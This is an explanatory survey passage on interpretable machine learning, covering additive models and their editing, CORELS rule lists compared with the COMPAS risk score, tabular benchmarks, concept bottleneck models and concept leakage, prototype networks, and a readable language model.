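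Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, showed this kind of ambiguity with artificial data. They trained an additive model on the three features that directly affected the outcome, then replaced one of them with a related feature. The average prediction error barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the two models led to different explanations of the data. Zhang et al. suggest showing experts several accurate models instead of one.

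Overlapping features also limit what an edit can achieve. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to train an EBM to identify those who had had a heart attack. With the same cut-off for everyone, it detected 89.0% of the men who had had one and 75.4% of the women. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting the curve for sex and every pair that included sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features accounted for much of the difference.

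Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced the gap to 1.0 point by also adding one constant to men's scores and another to women's. This has the same effect as giving each sex its own cut-off, and setting separate cut-offs directly worked about as well. But the model then wrongly flagged more people overall, and the difference between the sexes in how often a positive result was correct grew from 3.8 to 7.0 points. The editable curves made the change easy to inspect, but somebody still had to decide which kind of equality mattered most.

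Developers can also reduce a feature's influence without editing its curve by hand. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tuned an income-prediction EBM to give men and women more similar rates of positive predictions. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, with almost no change in AUC. But as the heart-attack model shows, a smaller role for sex itself doesn't prove that the predictions have become more equal.

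### When zero means "not measured"

The pneumonia model's curves for medical measurements could also mislead readers, because the records used zero both for tests that nobody had done and for results that staff assumed were normal. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, gave a lower risk to patients with a value of zero, which makes no sense if zero is read as a measurement. Caruana and colleagues think doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy.

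Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and there were no values between 40 and 120, which covers the normal range. The model's curve still crossed that gap. If a hospital began entering every patient's actual heart rate, the model would score most patients using a part of the curve with no data behind it. A reader could catch this only by checking how many patients had each value.

Caruana's slides recommend giving missing values a unique code so that they don't get mixed up with real measurements. The additive model in *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) instead sums simple rules, such as whether a laboratory value exceeds a threshold. A missing value triggers no rule and contributes nothing, so a missing heart rate isn't treated as a heart rate of zero. But this also discards the useful hint that a doctor saw no need for a test, unless the developer includes a separate rule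 for missing values.

### Edits that rest on judgment

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a program for editing a model's curves, and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which they called a conservative edit because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. They also raised the curve for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients, because they feared the model would deny care to very old people. The program showed that this edit would disproportionately affect women, who live longer on average.

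Wang and colleagues then asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of the five raised the scores anyway. One of the two thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another participant would have wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant warned that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program records every edit and lets users reverse it. This helps an auditor see what changed, but not judge whether the change was right.

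Editing a model can make its predictions worse, as Hsiao and colleagues found. Their EBM predicted where the ground would spread sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. It learned that very shallow groundwater made spreading less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at just two of them. When the researchers redrew the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance from a river, along with the terms that combined pairs of these features, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80.

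At one strongly shaken site near a river, the original model correctly predicted no spreading, while the edited model wrongly predicted it. Hsiao and colleagues defend the edited model's reasoning as physically sound and suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected the site. The case for this edit is weaker than for the asthma edit, because the doctors could explain why the test data would mislead a hospital, whereas the Christchurch edit made predictions worse without adding the missing factor. The edited model might still do better in another earthquake, but testing it on Christchurch sites can't establish that.

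### Too many curves to inspect

A doctor could work through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. To make it manageable, they sorted the terms separately for each patient. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top of the list showed 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

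Such a list is a good local explanation but a poor way to search for dangerous patterns. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, so it would have been near the bottom of an asthmatic patient's list, and a doctor who read only the top few terms would have missed it.

A language model could do some of the searching. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models of stroke outcomes, including EBMs. GPT-6 Astra could submit invented patients and see each model's predictions, but it couldn't see the curves. The researchers had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, nearly always listing it first. But the researchers had told it in the prompt which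 kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

It also reported many other problems, an average of 22.5 per audit for EBMs and 1.5 for logistic regression. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described a real but small feature, typically one of the many little steps in a curve built from trees. A person would still have to decide which steps mattered.

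Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising patterns in the unaltered models held for patients who joined the stroke trial later. Only 11% of the patterns that GPT-6 Astra listed held, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of features. This test helps weed out noise, but the asthma pattern would probably have passed it, since later patients with asthma would have received the same prompt care.

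## Rule lists and the COMPAS score: whether a readable model costs accuracy

A readable model can be as accurate as a more complex one. The best-known evidence comes from US criminal justice, where a list of three rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, however, gave up some accuracy when they chose readable models over neural networks. When a readable model is less accurate, courts and hospitals have to decide how many extra mistakes an explanation is worth.

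### A secret score and a list of three rules

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now Equivant, sells it, and US courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Scores of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Many of the inputs come from a questionnaire, which asks things like "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?" The formula is a trade secret, so defendants can't check how their answers led to their scores.

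In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, and published the data. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018) used 6,907 of these records to look for a readable model as accurate as COMPAS. In this data, reoffending means facing a new criminal charge within two years, which 46% of the people in the records did.

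Their program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), learns a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times on different portions of the records, and this list is typical of seven of the runs:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
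3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

(Another published version covers ages 21 to 23 in the second rule.)

A 19-year-old man with no prior offences fits the first rule, so the list predicts that he will reoffend, without checking the later rules. A 40-year-old man with three prior offences is too old for the first two rules and has one offence too few for the third, so the list predicts that he won't. Both explanations are complete, and each man can work out what would change his result. The younger man's prediction will switch to "no" when he turns 21 if his record stays clean, and the older man's would switch to "yes" with one more offence.

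A reader can also find oddities in the list without any data. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts "no" at age 20, "yes" at 21 and 22, and "no" again at 23.

### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS gives every possible list a score, and lower is better:

score = error + λ × number of rules

The error is the share of training records that the list gets wrong. The penalty λ (lambda) keeps the list short, and Angelino and colleagues set it to 0.005 for this data. A three-rule list that gets 33% of the records wrong scores 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. A fourth rule lowers the score only if it cuts the error by more than half a percentage point, which means correcting at least 32 of the 6,217 records in a training run.

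The search is large even for this small problem. From 13 yes-or-no features, the researchers built about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are about 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of these conditions, and about 25 billion for five. Most programs that learn trees or rules avoid such a search by being greedy. They pick the best first condition, then the best next one, and never go back. They can miss a better combination, and the user can't tell how much better it would have been.

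CORELS uses branch and bound to account for every possible list without scoring each one. It builds lists from the top, adding one condition at a time, and stores the best complete list found so far. For each unfinished list, it calculates a lower bound by adding the error the list's rules have already made to the penalties for those rules. Later rules can't correct that error because they apply only to people whom the earlier rules didn't match. If the lower bound is no better than the score of the best complete list, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it.

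Suppose the best score so far is 0.345, and the first two rules of another list already get 34% of all the records wrong. The lower bound is 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so no list that starts with those two rules can beat the best score. With 120 conditions left to add, CORELS has ruled out 120 three-rule lists, 14,280 four-rule lists and about 1.7 million five-rule lists in one step. It saves more work by dropping any rule that applies to too few people to offset its penalty, and by keeping only the best order of each set of conditions.

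When no unfinished lists remain, the search has proven that the best complete list is optimal. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that this took less than a minute on the Broward data. The proof applies to the training records, conditions and penalty used in the search. It doesn't show that the list will work on new defendants, or that a different kind of model couldn't do better.

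### Accuracy beside COMPAS

To measure accuracy on new people, Angelino and colleagues tested each of the ten lists on the tenth of the records that CORELS had not used to build it. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. The rule lists were right about 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS about 66.0%. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation across test sets, which was nearly two percentage points for each.

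Eight other algorithms, including random forests and logistic regression, did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy either. When limited to age and prior offences, CORELS found a list of two rules with comparable accuracy. The list predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

The extra inputs in COMPAS therefore do not seem to have improved accuracy here, and they create more chances for error. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, about 73% would.

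### Rudin's argument

Rudin, who helped to develop CORELS, argues more generally that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. She calls it a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. As an example, she cites a chart from DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

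Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past strokes. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data when the features are properly prepared. The small differences among the pneumonia models fit this pattern.

Rudin also objects to judging models on a fixed dataset. In practice, people read a model, find faults in the data, correct them and train again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included accounting records for cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse, meaning they had few terms.

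A more theoretical argument explains why an accurate simple model might exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues, builds on an idea that the statistician Leo Breiman named after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable, for instance within one percentage point. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody recorded, so once a model has captured the main patterns, extra complexity may barely reduce its error. Many different models can therefore have nearly the same error. According to the survey, work by Semenova and others shows that a large Rashomon set is more likely to include some interpretable models.

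The Broward results suggest a large Rashomon set, since a two-rule list, a three-rule list and a random forest were about equally accurate. A large set probably contains a readable model, but this isn't certain, and somebody still has to find it. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. The three-rule list predicts that the man of 19 with no prior offences will reoffend, and the two-rule list predicts that he won't. If a court can choose either list without losing accuracy, it needs some other reason for its choice.

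Rudin suggests two laws. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful problems.

### What the tie with COMPAS leaves open

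A tie on one dataset is limited evidence, particularly when every method does poorly. Predicting that no defendant in Broward County would reoffend would be right about 54% of the time, and the best models improved on that by only about 12 percentage points. Many defendants had the same recorded age, sex and number of prior offences but different outcomes, so any model limited to those features must get some of them wrong. Angelino and colleagues say that justice data does not currently support highly accurate predictions. A more complicated model might be more accurate on other data. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), another survey, says this can happen when the true relationship is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it.

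COMPAS is also a poor representative of complex models. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that the model would be interpretable if the company published it. Because CORELS is about as accurate as COMPAS, courts have a good reason not to buy a secret formula. The random forest's failure to beat CORELS is better evidence on whether complexity improves accuracy, but it comes from the same dataset.

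Rudin's argument is harder to make for images and text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks have an advantage on such data, but say that researchers can make the networks interpretable without losing accuracy. They also accept that "interpretable" means something different for these networks. A network might count as interpretable because it compares parts of a photograph with stored examples, even though people can't follow its whole calculation the way they can follow the rule list.

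The same flexibility affects the argument about tables. Rudin and colleagues concede that "there is almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", especially for extremely small models. They deny only a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they define more broadly than sparsity. A developer can therefore often recover accuracy by adding terms and still call the model interpretable. But a court that wants a list of three rules may have to accept lower accuracy than a court willing to use a 56-term model like the one for pneumonia.

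### Comparisons on more datasets

Earlier comparisons found that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, where the loss was limited, and one on public policy problems, which found no direct trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

The January 2026 study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is much larger, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. It included no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap between them and readable models. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, most methods had overlapping scores, with EBMs slightly ahead. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, and plain linear models were among the worst. Comparing black boxes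 only with a linear model can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy readable models lose.

The study also compared GOSDT, a method that searches for optimal sparse trees, with the usual greedy method. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and slightly less accurate, and training took about 100 times as long.

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) did include black boxes. The table below gives some of its results as macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and weights rare and common classes equally. XGBoost is a popular black box that adds up many boosted trees.

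| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| Customers leaving | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 |
| Income | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 |
| Car ratings | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 |
| Hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 |

Choosing the better of the two simple models each time would lose only 0.015 compared with XGBoost for credit risk and for customers leaving, but 0.098 for forest type and 0.190 for gestures. For car ratings, logistic regression does badly while a tree comes within 0.042 of XGBoost, so testing only one simple model can be misleading. Rudin and colleagues assume that developers do some basic data preparation, such as giving each category its own yes-or-no feature, and the worst logistic regression scores may partly reflect a lack of it.

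Rudin could also reply that the gesture data consists of sensor measurements, which are closer to pixels than to meaningful features. That objection is weaker for the forest data, whose features include elevation, slope and soil type. A readable model might lose even more accuracy there than the table shows, because a tree that classifies hundreds of thousands of patches of forest may be too large to read. But the table leaves out EBMs, which might have narrowed the gap.

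Elhadri and colleagues propose XNNTab, a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum of learned features. They describe each feature with short rules, such as "capital gain above $34,569". XNNTab scored 0.634 on gestures, almost level with XGBoost, and 0.878 on forest type. They call it fully interpretable, but an average forest prediction uses 115 active features. The rules are also post-hoc descriptions that don't always match the features. Each income rule printed in the paper covers between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. The network recovers much of the accuracy, but its explanations are far harder to check than the three rules for Broward County.

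### Tabular foundation models

Black-box models for tabular data have improved since 2025. One kind, the tabular foundation model, is a neural network pretrained on a vast number of datasets, many of them artificial. Given some labelled cases from a new dataset, it can predict the labels of the remaining cases without further training.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and gives a standard random forest a rating of 1000. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of the foundation models. In 2025 the best version of a linear model was rated 919 and XGBoost was rated 1446. By November 2026 the foundation model Seldon had reached 1904, and the leader was 94 points higher, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

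These ratings measure how often a method wins but not by how much. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 30.6% lower error than the linear model and 9.1% lower error than XGBoost, so linear models, at least, do lose accuracy.

Most of that gap in accuracy predates foundation models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings on 98 datasets from another benchmark. A tuned linear model scored 918, boosted trees 1,158, and TabICLv2, a foundation model some way behind the leaders, 1,176. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat TabPFN-3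 on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759.

Developers can make part of a foundation model readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last step of one such model, TabICL, with a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, so a doctor could see which earlier patients a prediction relied on. Across 55 datasets, the new model was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of TabICL. But the weights were spread about as widely as in a simple average of 29% of the past cases, which could mean thousands of patients. A version that used only the five most similar cases was right 81.28% of the time. Five cases are easy to inspect, but the network still measures similarity in a way nobody can follow.

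The evidence supports Rudin's weaker proposal, a reporting rule, better than her ban. A readable model is sometimes about as accurate as a black box and sometimes much less accurate, and nobody can be sure which before training a few good readable models. A reporting rule would make organisations train them. A ban would have to define "equally well", which is hard because a gap of one or two percentage points that is trivial in one hospital could lead to deaths in another.

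### A readable list can still be unfair

ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was much more likely to have wrongly predicted that a Black defendant would. Among those who did reoffend, it was more likely to have wrongly predicted that a white defendant would not. Angelino and colleagues found almost the same pattern in the errors of their rule lists.

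The lists do not mention race, and none of CORELS's optimal lists used it even when the researchers offered conditions that included it. But Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger, and had an average of 4.4 crimes on record compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Suppose that, among people who will not reoffend, 30% of Black defendants and 15% of white defendants have more than three prior offences. The third rule will then wrongly flag twice as large a share of the Black defendants. The data also records new charges rather than new crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will seem more likely to reoffend.

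Angelino and colleagues say it isn't clear that their models are fair, but that people can debate a model's fairness much more easily when they can see the model. Anyone can see from the first rule that a 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a "yes" and a 19-year-old woman with the same record gets a "no", and can object to it. But readers still need the data to find the unequal error rates, and the training objective to learn that CORELS treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A court that thought it worse to detain a harmless person than to release someone who reoffends would want a different list.

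## Concept bottleneck models: neural networks designed to be explained

A few short rules can't distinguish a crow from a blackbird in a photograph, so for images and text, designers who want an ante-hoc explanation can instead build a neural network that produces something readable before its answer. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts that a person would recognise, such as wing colour or bone spurs, and then calculates the answer from those scores alone.

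In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern neural networks. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as narrowing of the joint space, and the model had to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3.

### Correcting one bird

The model has two stages. The concept stage is a large neural network that takes in the pixels and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The answer stage can be much simpler. For the birds it was a weighted sum for each species, like the formula in Sokol's example. Here is an invented case with only three concepts and two species:

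| Concept | Score for this photo | Weight for crow | Weight for red-winged blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Red on wing | 0.1 | -3 | 3 |
| Thick beak | 0.7 | 1 | -1 |

The crow's total is 1.8 - 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2 and the blackbird's is 1.8 + 0.3 - 0.7 = 1.4, so the model answers "crow". A birdwatcher looking at the same photograph notices a red patch on the shaded wing and changes the score for red on the wing from 0.1 to 1. The totals become -0.5 and 4.1, and the answer changes to "red-winged blackbird". Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention, and it requires no retraining. The weights also give a counterfactual explanation, since any score above about 0.23 for red on the wing would have changed the answer.

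This explanation starts at the concept scores, so it doesn't show why the model gave "red on the wing" only 0.1. The stage that produces those scores is as hard to follow as any other neural network. The birdwatcher could catch the mistake only because she could see the bird.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as for the answer. In independent training, the answer stage learns from the human concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished concept stage produces, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

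answer error + λ × concept error

With a small λ, training can change the concept scores to improve the answer, even if the scores then match their named concepts less closely. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the knees. The table below shows their results, which are now mainly of historical interest. The knee column shows root-mean-square error, roughly the typical error in grades.

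| Model | Wrong species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary network. That is fair for the knee task, where the bottleneck models did slightly better. On the bird task, the joint model made 2.4 more mistakes per hundred photographs than the ordinary network, and the other two bottleneck models each made over six more.

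The bottleneck models made fewer errors than an ordinary network when backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of scene for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. A concept like "black wings" appears in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a less useful shortcut for predicting it.

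To study corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept scores with the labels stored in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten were corrected, because its answer stage had learned from true labels. But corrections made a joint knee model trained with a λ of only 0.01 slightly worse, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Corrections also improved the bird results, though Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

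### When a score carries more than its name

Suppose the concept stage gives crows a score of about 0.93 for "black wings" and ravens about 0.97, although both have black wings. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the answer stage can use the small difference to tell the species apart. An explanation that credits black wings for the answer "raven" would mislead, because the difference in scores might come from the beak or even the sky. A birdwatcher who confirmed a crow's black wings by raising the score from 0.93 to 1 could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

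This problem is concept leakage, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls the most fundamental drawback of training on labelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it and Y is the answer, the concept leaks when

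I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The score contains more information about the species than the true wing colour does. A score can also leak information about another concept.

The bird dataset makes leakage easy. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, to reduce noise. A network could therefore recognise the species first and predict the concepts from it, including a leg colour that the photograph doesn't show. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these shared labels match the original labels for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time.

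Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts alone could identify a bird. They trained classifiers on the original concept labels for each photograph, without the image, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. Published concept models exceed 70%, a gap large enough to require an explanation. Part of it may be legitimate, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and a model's score can capture degrees that a yes-or-no label omits.

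Saralajew and colleagues found part of the explanation in concept embedding models, a popular variant that stores a list of numbers alongside each concept score and calculates its answer from those lists. One such model named the right species 67.5% of the time. When they trained a simple classifier on the visible scores alone, it was right only 52.2% of the time, so some of the information the model used was hidden from the reader.

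A version trained on the shared labels did worse in another test. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept described, such as the wing for a wing-colour concept. The model's answer changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone watching the scores would hardly have noticed that the evidence was gone.

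### Reducing leakage, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no, which removes the difference between 0.93 and 0.97. This may not be enough, because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no values can still identify a species. In one of Saralajew and colleagues' models, a classifier was right about 72% of the time with either the full or the rounded scores.

Restricting each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels had a much larger effect. The classifier's accuracy fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the original concept labels support, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.4%. Joint training raised the classifier's accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 70.6%, which suggests that the scores had come to encode the species. Even with small patches and no joint training, scores for wings and tails often depended on the bird's head, because the head helps identify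 the species and every photograph of a species had the same labels. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced this dependence.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, because that model predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore had little to do with the answer.

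Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model whose list lacks "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles unless the scores for other concepts carry the missing information. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and people can still improve its answers by correcting concepts. Developers can encourage this by training the model to answer well after every concept has been corrected. This is a good argument for a tool that experts will correct, but a weaker one for a person who only reads the explanation, because the scores would still include evidence that the concept names don't describe. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

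A longer list of concepts costs more to label. The original bird dataset has 312 attributes for each photograph, or about 3.7 million judgements in all. Medical concepts may also need expensive experts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which a layperson could spot a fracture, but recognising an enlarged heart took a nurse or physician, and some concepts needed a radiologist. Concept labels can partly offset this expense by reducing the number of training images needed. With about a quarter of the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential model performed as well as the ordinary network did with all of them.

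Developers can avoid human labelling by having another AI model supply the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested one of these "label-free" models by shuffling its concepts so that they no longer matched the images. If the answers had depended on what the concepts meant, accuracy should have dropped to chance (10% for ten classes). Instead, the model leaked strongly, because its answer stage could predict the class from the exact values of the scores. Testing for leakage is therefore more important when an AI model supplies the concepts.

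### Networks that compare parts

A prototype network explains its answer with examples instead of named concepts. It compares regions of a new photograph with typical parts it has learned for each species, and adds up the similarities. The explanation might show that a wing in the new photograph looks like one in a training photograph of a red-winged blackbird. Nobody has to label wing colours, but the reader must work out whether the wings are similar in colour, shape or lighting.

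The comparison is also misleading if the numbers that describe the wing contain information about the rest of the bird. This happens in vision transformers, the networks used for much of today's image recognition. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. Each layer then mixes information among the patches through a step called self-attention, so the numbers for the wing soon reflect the head and the background too.

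In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing networks rely on this mixing. They processed each region separately, so that no information passed between regions, and then had the network classify the bird as usual.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Regions kept apart | Kept apart and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
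| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

These networks were not trained on isolated regions, so the middle column exaggerates the problem. The retrained PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, but the two prototype networks did not. In a separate test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a region with a plain colour. ProtoPNet and ProtoViT still assigned it more than 80% of its original evidence.

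Their own network, IsoPartFormer, keeps the regions separate by dividing the bird into six parts and processing each one alone. It also processes each of the 15 possible pairs, so that it can use combinations of parts, and attributes that evidence to the pair. Its answer is the exact sum of the contributions from the parts and pairs. It named 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for a version that let the parts mix. The size of a part's contribution also predicted well how much the answer changed when Tomczyk and colleagues removed that part. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, and no competitor exceeded 0.34.

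The guarantee is incomplete because another network uses the whole image to decide where the parts are. When Tomczyk and colleagues reran this network to locate the parts again after each removal, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

They also ran a pilot study with 33 people. Each participant saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, one for each of four possible species, and picked the explanation they thought belonged to the true species. Their choices matched the model's answer in 51 of 99 trials with IsoPartFormer, 46 with ProtoViT, 38 with Grad-CAM (a post-hoc method that draws heat maps) and 33 with PDiscoFormer. Guessing would give about 25 matches.

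Tomczyk and colleagues take this as a sign that faithful explanations make a model easier to anticipate. The evidence is weak, because the lead over ProtoViT is only five trials and participants were trying to identify the bird, which tests forward simulation only indirectly. In another task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the model's hidden answer was right. Guessing would score 50%. Grad-CAM did best at 64.6%, and IsoPartFormer reached 53.4%. The faithful explanation apparently helped people less than a heat map did in deciding whether to trust an answer.

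### Language models built to be readable

Concept bottlenecks are harder to build for language, because no fixed list of concepts covers everything people write about. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because it discards information that isn't on its list. Designers can add an extra channel for information the named concepts leave out.

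Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has such a channel and appears to be the largest language model designed to be readable as of late 2026. It has 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the company's February release note, *Steerling-8B* (2026). Experimental models of this kind are usually much smaller. The concept-based language models compared in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) have between 5 and 10 million parameters.

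*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how Guide Labs built it. An automated system extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The developers placed a concept layer just before the final step, in which the model scores every possible next token. Each score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the unnamed remainder. Users can therefore see which concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

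As in the bird example, the explanation begins at the concept layer, after most of the model's parameters. An exact sum also can't rule out leakage, because it shows how much a concept contributed but not whether its score reflects only that concept.

On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that didn't change with scale. But these are all small models. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than either GPT-3 or Steerling-8B. Nobody has yet shown that a concept layer would work as well in a model that capable.

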